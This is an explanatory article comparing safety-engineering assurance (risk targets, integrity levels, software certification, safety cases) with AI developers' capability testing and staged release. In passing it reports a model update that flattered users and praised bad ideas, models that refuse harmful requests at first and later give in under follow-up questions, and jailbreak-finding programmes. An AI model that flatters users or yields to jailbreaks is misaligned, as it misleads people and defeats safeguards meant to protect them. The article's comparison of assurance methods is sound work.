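# Evidence requirements and failure base rates in safety assurance for AI systems

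## What safety assurance is and who disagrees about it

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a system's risk is low enough, both before it goes into use and for as long as it stays in use. Assurance here means confidence justified by evidence that other people can check, not by the designer's own feeling that the system is safe. Anyone putting an aircraft, a railway signal or an AI model into service has to decide how safe it must be and what evidence would show that it is that safe. Engineers who certify aircraft and companies that train large AI models tend to answer both questions differently. They also use some of the same words, including "safety", to mean different things.

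### Harm, risk and tolerable risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a common vocabulary for people who draft safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a pan of hot oil is a hazard. The probability of harm depends on how often somebody cooks with it, how often the oil catches fire, and whether a lid is within reach, while the severity depends on how bad the burns would be.

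Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards have lowered it, and it never reaches zero. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO/IEC therefore advise against using the word "safe" as a label. For example, they recommend "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", which buyers may take as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

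Under this definition, a laboratory can measure how often a system fails and how much damage follows, but no measurement of the system alone can establish that it is safe, because safety also depends on the risk people accept. That risk varies with use and over time. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of engineers and computer scientists, uses aircraft as an example. The tolerable risk for the same aeroplane differs between commercial and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted dangers that people would not accept in flying today.

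ISO/IEC prescribe an iterative process for bringing risk down to the tolerable level. The assessor works out who will use the product, what they will use it for, and how they will predictably misuse it; lists the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal; estimates the risk from each one; and, if any risk is too high, reduces it and repeats the process. The first step is easy for a hedge trimmer but very hard for a general-purpose AI model, which people may ask for a poem, a tax calculation or a piece of control software within the same hour. The National Academies committee similarly observes that models such as GPT have a broader scope than anything before them, which makes it hard to characterise the conditions under which people use them.

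### Failure rates, base rates and reference classes

A failure rate is how often a system fails per unit of exposure, and the unit matters as much as the number. Take a smoke alarm, with invented figures. Suppose that it stays silent in 1 fire out of 100. Its failure rate is 0.01 per demand, a demand being an occasion on which the alarm ought to sound. Suppose also that a home has a fire once in 50 years. The household then faces a fire without warning at a rate of

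$$0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{50} = 0.0002 \text{ per year},$$

or once in 5,000 years. Across 5 million such homes, that makes 1,000 silent alarms a year. All these figures describe the same alarm. Somebody who quotes one of them without its unit can make the device sound superb or scandalous.

In aviation, for example, the National Academies committee cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million sectors, where a sector is one flight from take-off to landing. That is roughly one in 9 million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The same aircraft would have a different figure if the risk were measured per hour in the air instead of per flight.

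A new system has no record of its own, so engineers start from a base rate, the failure rate observed in a group of comparable systems called the reference class. Guide 51 allows assessors to evaluate a risk this way, by comparison with similar products. The difficulty is deciding which products are similar. The record of the last ten smoke alarm models is a good starting point for a new model with the same sensor, but it may be nearly worthless for one with a new kind of sensor, and the old data cannot show which case applies. The obvious reference class for a new airliner is other modern jets. For a new AI model, one could choose the same company's earlier models, commercial software, or powerful new technologies in general. These classes give very different starting estimates, and much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from people choosing different ones, often without saying so.

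### The safety case

Engineers in several industries gather their evidence into a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, taken from its own defence standard, describes this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

A safety case has three parts: a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is the statement somebody wants others to accept, for instance that a certain smoke alarm will sound in at least 99 of 100 kitchen fires. The evidence might include results from a test chamber, battery measurements and customer complaints. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it would give reasons to think that fires in the test chamber resemble real kitchen fires and that customers report alarms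 that fail to sound.

The phrase about application and environment limits what a safety case covers. A case for the alarm in a kitchen does not cover the same alarm in a steamy bathroom, for which the maker would need a new argument. This limit suits products that are used where the designer intended. People disagree about, among other things, whether it can suit a model that anyone may connect to anything.

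### Safety engineers and AI developers

Safety engineers identify hazards in systems such as aircraft, reactors and trains, and show that the risk is tolerable. AI developers are companies and teams that train general-purpose AI models. Downstream developers, who build products on top of those models, often have to rely on evidence that somebody else produced. Safety engineers and AI developers differ in what they learn, what they make, and what they think a test is for.

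In a safety engineering project, the team first writes down what each component must do, analyses how it could fail and what would follow, and sets requirements that the finished system has to meet. A separate group then carries out verification and validation, so that the designers do not check their own work. The National Academies committee describes verification as establishing whether the team built the system correctly, and validation as establishing whether it was the right system to build.

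In machine learning, developers choose a large set of examples and let an algorithm adjust millions or billions of numerical parameters until the model's errors on those examples are small. No document lists what each part of the model must do. The examples serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Researchers commonly measure a trained model's accuracy on a benchmark, a shared set of test items for comparing models. They present the results at their own conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while safety engineers go to the meetings of their separate industries. The National Academies committee wants computer science departments and AI programmes to teach systems and safety engineering, which suggests that many of their students are not learning it now.

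Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports how two members of that committee put the contrast. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, whereas people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case, particularly where the risk is high. A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose that a pedestrian detector is right in 99% of ordinary scenes but in only 60% of scenes with a wheelchair user at night, and that such scenes make up one in a thousand test images. Its average accuracy is

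$$0.999 \times 0.99 + 0.001 \times 0.60 \approx 0.9896,$$

which hardly differs from the 99% it would score if it handled every scene equally well. A researcher comparing detectors by their averages could easily miss the problem. For a safety engineer the problem is those night scenes, in which the detector gets four out of ten wrong. Nor is the pattern an accident of the example: the National Academies committee notes that learning algorithms tend to buy a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases and better on common ones.

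George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, told Frueh's audience that safety engineers and machine learning researchers have different design philosophies. Safety engineers restrict the domain in which a system operates until they can vouch for its performance there, while machine learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere. A developer who follows the second philosophy gets a very useful product but loses the restricted domain that made the engineer's evidence manageable.

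Safety-critical industries also generally expect proof before a system enters service. But the National Academies committee writes that with fast-moving machine learning products, people can end up presuming that a system performs well until it demonstrably fails.

### What the National Academies found

The National Academies committee calls Finding 1-1 the most important in its study. The finding is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have "different methods, standards, and cultures", which they must reconcile if machine learning is to deliver its benefits in safety-critical physical systems. The committee adds that there is "minimal interaction" between the two. In its view, machine learning researchers appear ready to enter dangerous domains without carefully examining all the risks, while the safety-critical community is sceptical of AI models, and certain standards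 forbid some uses of them outright. The committee also compares the error rates each community is used to, which differ enormously.

This is the judgement of a National Academies committee, reached by deliberation. The members heard from researchers, automation experts and safety professionals, and outside reviewers criticised the draft, but nobody surveyed engineers and developers with the same questions. Of the ten members at the end, eight came from universities, one from IBM and one from Microsoft. None lists an aircraft maker, a nuclear operator or a railway as an employer. They were well placed to describe how the two fields publish and teach, but somewhat less so to report what practising certification engineers think.

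The National Academies committee studied learned components in physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid, with knowledge as of the end of 2024. It did not focus on chatbots or other purely digital products, and it did not examine the release decisions of the companies behind general-purpose models. Applying Finding 1-1 to those companies is therefore an extrapolation, though a plausible one, since they use the same methods and draw on the same research community.

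### AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers are mostly a different group from safety engineers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a community that has historically worked on robustness, alignment (getting a system to pursue what people actually want), failures that occur when conditions in use differ from the training data, and long-term existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or future). Members of this community often worry about AI more than safety engineers or AI developers do, although some work for AI developers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers concerned with existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

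Not everyone accepts that the traditions are separate. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) presents AI safety as an organic evolution of traditional technological safety research, because so much of the published work builds and tests practical methods, such as defences against inputs designed to fool a model. The methods are similar, but two fields can arrive at similar methods without sharing training, standards or a sense of when a product is ready, and those are what bear on a decision to deploy. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and objects that this definition excludes projects that a broader one would keep. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds from an engineering perspective to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned. It contrasts the technical AI safety discourse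 with the engineer Nancy Leveson's discipline of system safety, which analyses the organisation around a machine as much as the machine itself.

AI safety researchers and safety engineers use the word "safety" differently. The National Academies committee uses it only for physical harm to people, property and the environment, and treats that as one part of a wider AI safety discussion that includes privacy, fairness and economic inequality. So how alarmed a person is about AI is a poor guide to what evidence they would accept. An AI safety researcher who fears catastrophe may never have written a hazard analysis. Talk of extinction may seem fanciful to a safety engineer who would still keep a language model out of a control room.

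### Three positions

There are three main positions on what evidence deployment requires. Safety engineers want proof before use that the risk is tolerable, with numerical integrity levels for the functions on which lives depend. AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, and release in stages. A third group takes a position between these two and would keep the safety case but adapt it, and the standards around it, to machine learning. Part of the dispute is about whether any feasible amount of testing can show a very low failure rate, how much can be learned from failure rates measured in use, and how to estimate the rate of disasters that have not happened. Another part is about who sets the acceptable risk and who carries the burden of proof, which determines what happens when there is no evidence either way. People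 who differ on these points can read the same test results and make opposite decisions about release. Surveys give only a partial answer to how many experts hold each position.

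## The safety engineers' position: show that risk is tolerable before use

Safety engineers want the evidence before first use because a design error discovered through an accident harms people other than the maker. Airline passengers cannot inspect the flight control software, and people who live beside a chemical plant never agreed to help test it. Operating experience is also a poor way to find the worst failures. An error that causes one crash in every 10 million flight hours can stay hidden through years of good service, while the maker delivers hundreds more aircraft that contain it.

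Analysis before use is also comparatively cheap. The National Academies committee notes that engineers pay far more to fix an error late in a design than while they are still working out the requirements. Safety engineers can also point to commercial aviation, which requires this analysis and where fatal accidents are very rare. Pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation also contribute to that record, so it cannot show how much of the safety comes from analysis before use. But aviation does show that an industry can require such analysis and still put thousands of aircraft into service.

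Safety engineers demand proof because they expect parts to fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), tells designers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. With narrow exceptions, a maker cannot avoid this rule by showing that the component is extremely reliable.

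### From a hazard to a failure rate

Engineers start by listing the system's functions. For each one, they ask what would happen if it stopped, started at the wrong moment or gave a wrong result. Aircraft makers call this a functional hazard assessment, and they carry it out for the whole aircraft and for each system. If a system is simple and closely resembles one already in service, the FAA lets them draw on the older system's record. For a complex system, they have to work systematically through the failures that could occur, individually or in combination.

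Engineers then rate how bad each failure would be, and the rating determines how often it may happen. These are the FAA's classes for large aircraft:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
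| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A target for a whole accident is of little use to somebody designing a valve, so engineers divide it among the safeguards. Take a chemical tank, with invented figures. The pressure rises dangerously once in 5 years, and the regulator tolerates one explosion in 100,000 years. Two safeguards stand in between: a relief valve that sticks on 1 occasion in 100, and an automatic system that shuts off the feed. If the two fail independently, the shutdown system's probability of failure $p$ must satisfy

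$$0.2 \times 0.01 \times p \le 0.00001 \text{ per year}, \quad\text{so}\quad p \le 0.005.$$

The shutdown system may therefore fail at most once in 200 demands. That puts it in the second of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which engineers have adapted for cars and railways:

| Level | Failures per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or all the time |
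|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The two columns express nearly the same risk. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so a function that is needed once a year and fails 1 time in 10 will fail about once in 100,000 hours. The National Academies committee suggests, for example, that traffic lights could need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4.

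Next, engineers gather evidence that the design meets its targets. They work upwards from each part, asking what its failure would do to the system, and downwards from each accident, asking which combinations of failures could cause it. They record the downward analysis as a fault tree and enter failure rates for the parts. They also have to check that the safeguards are independent. Suppose that on 1 occasion in 1,000, the same sticky residue blocks both the relief valve and the shutdown system's pressure sensor. The tank then explodes at least 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 times per year, or once in 5,000 years. That is 20 times the tolerable rate, even though each safeguard met its own target. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent.

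A design can meet the target for total risk and still break other rules. In an FAA worked example, seven combinations of failures can each cause the same catastrophe on a flight of two and a half hours. Their combined rate is about 0.9 catastrophes per billion hours, which meets the target, but three of the seven break other rules. One of the three depends on a backup that can fail without anybody noticing. The chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it is 4 in 1,000, and the limit for such hidden failures is 1 in 1,000. The designer would have to change the backup or have mechanics check it more often.

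Finally, someone who did not do the work assesses it. IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessor when the stakes are higher. An independent person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 calls for an independent organisation. In the United States, the FAA decides whether an aircraft maker has complied, but it acts partly through people it designates, some of whom work for the manufacturer.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

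British regulators worked out the target for catastrophic failures in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of those came from the design of the aircraft's systems. A new design should do no worse, so all its system failures together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours.

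That total was awkward to use. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European counterpart of the American guidance, explains that nobody could tell whether a design met it until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft numerically. Regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

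The International Federation of Airworthiness compares the starting figure of one accident per million hours to one accident in a long lifetime, since a person who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours. One accident per billion hours is one in 114,000 years, far longer than anybody could run a test.

The three numbers in the formula are not equally well supported. The accident rate was a real base rate, at least to an order of magnitude, and the 10% was a rough estimate. The 100 was chosen for convenience, and the European text says its drafters assumed it "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, system failures alone would cause one accident per million hours, the same rate as from all causes combined in the 1960s.

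The wording of the target can also make it sound stronger than it is. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. If a maker sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit would cause an average of 0.06 accidents over those 60 million hours, so most such fleets would never have one. But 100 conditions at the limit would cause an average of six. Each condition can therefore meet the definition separately, but the aircraft as a whole meets it only if most conditions are well below the limit.

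The FAA warns against relying too heavily on the one-in-a-billion figure, which applies only to hazards that designers can control statistically and is not a goal for the accident rate. A calculated result up to three times the limit may still pass because such calculations are uncertain, but a result within the limit does not pass if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency has kept the Concorde values because, used together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, they have given acceptable results in service. Those results are a reasonable ground for keeping the whole method, but they are not evidence that any particular failure occurs less than once in a billion hours.

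Some of the inputs are also very uncertain. The FAA lists two figures these calculations can use for how often a flight gets into a condition that calls for a stall warning, the alarm that the wings are about to lose lift. In-service observation gives 1 flight in 100, while a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre gives about 1 in 250,000, so the choice between them changes the result by a factor of 2,500. The agency has abandoned this kind of calculation for emergency exits and lighting, because evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could demonstrate a probability. It requires particular design features or specific reliability tests instead.

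In *RA1230 Issue 6*, Britain's Military Aviation Authority accepts a cumulative probability of one in a million per flying hour of losing an aircraft to a technical fault. This is about ten times looser than the equivalent civil total of one in 10 million. The civil figure of one in a billion isn't comparable because it applies to each failure condition separately, while the military target covers all technical faults together.

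### Software without a failure rate

Engineers can measure how often parts such as pumps and relays wear out or break, but software does not wear out. A program with an error goes wrong every time the triggering input arrives, and how often that happens depends on the flight as much as on the program. Engineers used to find design errors in simple systems by testing them exhaustively. The FAA acknowledges that for complex, integrated systems this may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It lets makers rely instead on development assurance, the planned, systematic work of finding and correcting errors in the requirements, design and code.

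For airborne software the usual guide is DO-178C. Engineers assign each program a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to, with A for catastrophic failures and E for those with no effect on safety. The developers then have to meet a set of objectives: 26 at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. For example, they trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to a requirement so that nothing is there without a reason. They review the code against its design. They also measure how much of the program their tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A the testers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. A rule might, for instance, deploy the brakes if the wheels are down and the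 speed is high, or if the pilot overrides. Its three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough for level A.

DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level, and it warns engineers not to infer one. A level A program can serve a function that may fail at most once in a billion hours, but nobody has shown that the program itself fails that rarely. Similarly, engineers using IEC 61508 calculate failure rates for hardware, but for software they follow techniques that the standard recommends for each SIL.

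Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that regulators should set an acceptable failure probability for an AI system and have someone verify it statistically. They cite aviation's one-in-a-billion target as proof that such thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. Aviation does set that threshold, but for software, the part most like an AI model, its engineers do not verify the failure probability and instead check that the developers did the required work.

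How much can such process evidence say about a failure rate? John Rushby, a computer scientist who has written extensively on software certification, has proposed a link: the work gives confidence that a program contains no dangerous error at all. Suppose that it justifies 99.9% confidence, and that if there is an error after all, it causes a catastrophe once in a million hours. The overall probability is then

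$$0.001 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}.$$

So process evidence can in principle support a claim of a very low failure rate without a billion hours of testing. The 99.9% figure is hard to justify, though. A developer who has met all 71 objectives has good reason to be more confident than one who has met 26, but no accepted formula converts either count into a probability.

The position's other support is aviation's safety record. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. That is impressive if true, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but those requirements were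 wrong, as was the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and react in time. A count of software failures can therefore exclude both crashes, even though the software's behaviour contributed to them.

### Leveson's objection to component probabilities

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that this way of counting misses much of what causes accidents. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, and that an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. *Engineering a Safer World* uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as an example. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, as engineers knew they might, and the software mistook this for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the surface. On this account, the legs and sensors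 worked and the software followed its requirements, so making them more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

If she is right, a fault tree built from component failure rates can give a reassuring total while omitting the most likely accident. Human behaviour is especially hard to include. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors, so the most carefully calculated part of an aircraft's safety assessment leaves out one of the main ways things go wrong. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers look at each command a person or computer can give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it or to give it at the wrong time. They then design the system so that those situations cannot arise.

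One reply from safety engineers is that good practice already covers much of this. The FAA expects manufacturers to consider crew and maintenance errors, check the requirements for mistakes and study how systems affect one another, and it treats the numbers as a supplement to judgement. Carmakers have added ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation it can't handle. The 737 MAX shows that engineers can have such rules and still miss a dangerous interaction, though any method, including Leveson's, can fail if applied carelessly.

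The other reply is that Leveson's method produces a list of dangerous situations and the constraints that would prevent them, but no estimate of how often the constraints will fail. A regulator deciding whether a design needs a third backup still wants some idea of how often two would fail together. Leveson can answer that a misleading number is worse than none, which is true when it leads people to overlook the main hazard. But the numbers are useful for random failures of well-understood parts, and discarding them would be a mistake. Her criticism is strongest for software and people, where the data are weakest and the dangerous interactions are hardest to foresee.

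### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson also objects that safety cases can encourage confirmation bias. In a 2011 paper on their use in regulation, she wrote that a team asked to argue that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is safe and explain away evidence that it isn't. She prefers the older tradition of hazard analysis, in which engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

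The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise and did not remove the fire hazard.

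Haddon-Cave nevertheless concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the hazard, and he recommended reforming safety cases instead of abolishing them. He wanted shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Rushby and the safety researcher Robin Bloomfield have since argued that authors should search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. Defenders can also argue that confirmation bias is not unique to safety cases. A team filling in a regulator's checklist may be just as eager to finish, and it records less of its reasoning for outsiders to challenge.

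These remedies are sensible, but there is little evidence on whether they work, or on whether safety cases do better than the alternatives. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *System Safety Practice*, searched for published empirical studies of how well the methods used in practice keep software and control systems from contributing to hazards, and found none. Safety engineers, who ask others for evidence, have the general safety record of their industries and the lessons of individual accidents, but very little that isolates the effect of a particular method.

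### What 124 practitioners reported

Gleirscher and Nyokabi also asked safety practitioners how they work. They advertised an online questionnaire in LinkedIn groups, on mailing lists and through similar channels between July and September 2017, and received 124 responses, 93 of them complete. The most common fields were aerospace and automotive, and most respondents were from Europe and the United States.

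Respondents rated how valuable seven sources of knowledge are for safety decisions. At least 80% gave a high or very high rating to each of the top three, which were experience from earlier safety projects, expert opinion and reports of past accidents. Recommendations from management ranked last, with 17% rating them that highly. The authors conclude that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and the memory of earlier projects. This differs considerably from the textbook procedure, in which a calculated risk meets a numerical target.

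The gap may be smaller than it looks, however. None of the seven sources was a test result, a fault tree or a measured failure rate, so respondents could not directly say that they valued calculation more than experience. They also rated what they found valuable, but nobody observed their decisions. The sample is small and self-selected, with an estimated 0.1% to 5% of the members of any one channel responding. The finding is best read as evidence that judgement plays a large part, and it cannot show that judgement has replaced analysis. A large role for judgement agrees with the FAA's insistence that numbers should complement it.

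The free-text answers describe how the process can go wrong in ordinary companies. One practitioner complained of a "transfer of concern from assessment to compliance". Another said that when engineers are kept out of the early stages, safety becomes more expensive and they become "a late check in the box". Among respondents, 36% said that economic factors often strongly influence how people handle hazards, while 48% said that this happens only rarely or occasionally.

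These practitioners largely agree with Leveson's main point. About 89% rejected the idea that a lack of failures reduces the need for safety work, and Gleirscher and Nyokabi found no sign in their sample of the confusion between safety and reliability that she had described. Respondents who know the difference may still lack the tools to act on it. The survey also asked how adequate current standards and methods are for seven kinds of application. The median answer was "adequate" for air traffic control and medical systems, and "slightly adequate" for self-driving cars and drones. AI and machine learning was the only category with a median of "not adequate". Respondents gave these answers in 2017, before general-purpose language models came into wide use.

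## The AI developers' position: test for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, release in stages

Developers of general-purpose models can agree with those practitioners that existing standards do not suit AI, but still reject the engineers' conclusion that such a system should be proven safe before release. Their argument starts with how a model acquires its abilities.

### Why developers start with tests

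A language model has no list of functions from which a hazard assessment could start. Nobody designs it to find security flaws or explain laboratory chemistry. It gains both abilities from the same training that teaches it to summarise a contract, and its developer discovers them by testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter, so the company relies on proxies, meaning tests and observations in more limited settings.

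Developers expect users to find some of what the tests miss. OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and within days users were posting examples of the model flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update, which had done well in its own tests and in a trial with a small share of users. The company later said that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because the measured results looked good. Release exposed the failure, but OpenAI might have caught it earlier by giving more weight to its testers' concerns.

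It could also undo the update, but not every failure can be reversed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) singles out risks that are severe and "instantaneous or irremediable" for advance preparation, because learning from experience does not work for irreversible harms.

Developers also argue that waiting has costs. OpenAI expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from the same abilities it tracks as dangerous, such as skill in biology and computer security. Suppose, with invented figures, that a medical model would save 1,000 lives a year. Six more months of testing would cost 500 lives but halve the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If that chance was 1 in 1,000 to begin with, the testing saves on average

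$$0.0005 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 500 \text{ lives},$$

and the two choices come out even. If it was 1 in 100, waiting saves ten times as many lives as it costs. If it was 1 in 100,000, waiting saves 5 lives and costs 500. So the cost of delay is a real consideration, but how much it should count depends on the probability of a disaster, which is the number developers are least able to measure.

### From a test result to a release

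The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold could create new ones. By severe harm OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars.

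Testers first try to draw out everything the model can do. They may use a version that has not learned to refuse requests, give it tools, and let it try many times, since a determined user would do the same. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that all three called for such tests, typically during training and both before and after deployment.

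A poor score is reassuring only if the test was easier than the real task. If a model can't answer textbook questions about viruses, it is unlikely to guide anybody through making one. Even if it answers them all, it may be of little practical help, because laboratory work has difficulties that no exam includes. Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer has to build harder ones or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it extended its monitoring before it was sure. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

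OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model that reaches the High threshold before deploying it, and must also do so during development if the model reaches Critical. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports and assesses the residual risk. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. By contrast, IEC 61508 calls for assessment by an independent organisation at its highest integrity level.

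OpenAI then released Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got access from 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

The procedure broadly resembles the engineers', but it sets no limits like the FAA's on how often each class of failure may happen. OpenAI describes severe harm and says that safeguards must sufficiently minimise its risk, but it doesn't say what probability would be low enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, criticised the sections on safeguards for containing almost nothing about the level of assurance and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could answer that the chance of misuse depends on how many people attempt it and how skilled they are, so any figure would be a guess. That is a fair point about malicious users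 but less persuasive for accidents, where a developer can at least count how often a model oversteps its instructions in a fixed set of tasks.

Developers can also set a measurable goal without claiming to know the absolute risk, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all those outsiders combined, starting with the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It marked the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the rewards programmes it had run between April and September. Because Anthropic stated the test in advance, outsiders can hold it to that standard. But the comparison measures only how well Anthropic searches,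 so it doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain.

The tests themselves may mislead. Business Standard describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026, which criticises the common practice of sending a model one harmful request and recording whether it refuses. A model may refuse at first and give in after several follow-up questions. Anthropic therefore recommends simulated conversations, in which a single bad answer at any point means failure. The difference can be large. If a model gives a bad answer on 2% of turns, and the turns are independent, it will do so at least once in a 20-turn conversation with probability

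$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

The same model could therefore score 98% on one test and 67% on the other. Anthropic also warns that an AI model grading the answers may pass a response that contains dangerous information because it also contains a warning.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind require

The early policies that METR compared all set conditions under which a developer would halt development or deployment because its safeguards were insufficient. The best-known example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels of protection in biology laboratories. If a model needed a higher level, Anthropic could not proceed with it until the matching safeguards were in place.

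Anthropic (2026) announced a thorough rewrite on 24 February, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the rewrite dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

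Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own duties. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review, and the old safety levels have moved to an appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure. Anthropic now relies less on rules fixed in advance and more on judgements it explains publicly. A safety engineer would probably call that a weaker requirement. Anthropic can reply that a promise to stop even if its competitors didn't would have meant little if competition had forced the company to break it.

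Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection. Testers set alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, company bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council then review and approve a response plan. The framework's September 2025 version also calls for a review of the safety case before the company launches a model that has reached a relevant level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends that review to large-scale internal use.

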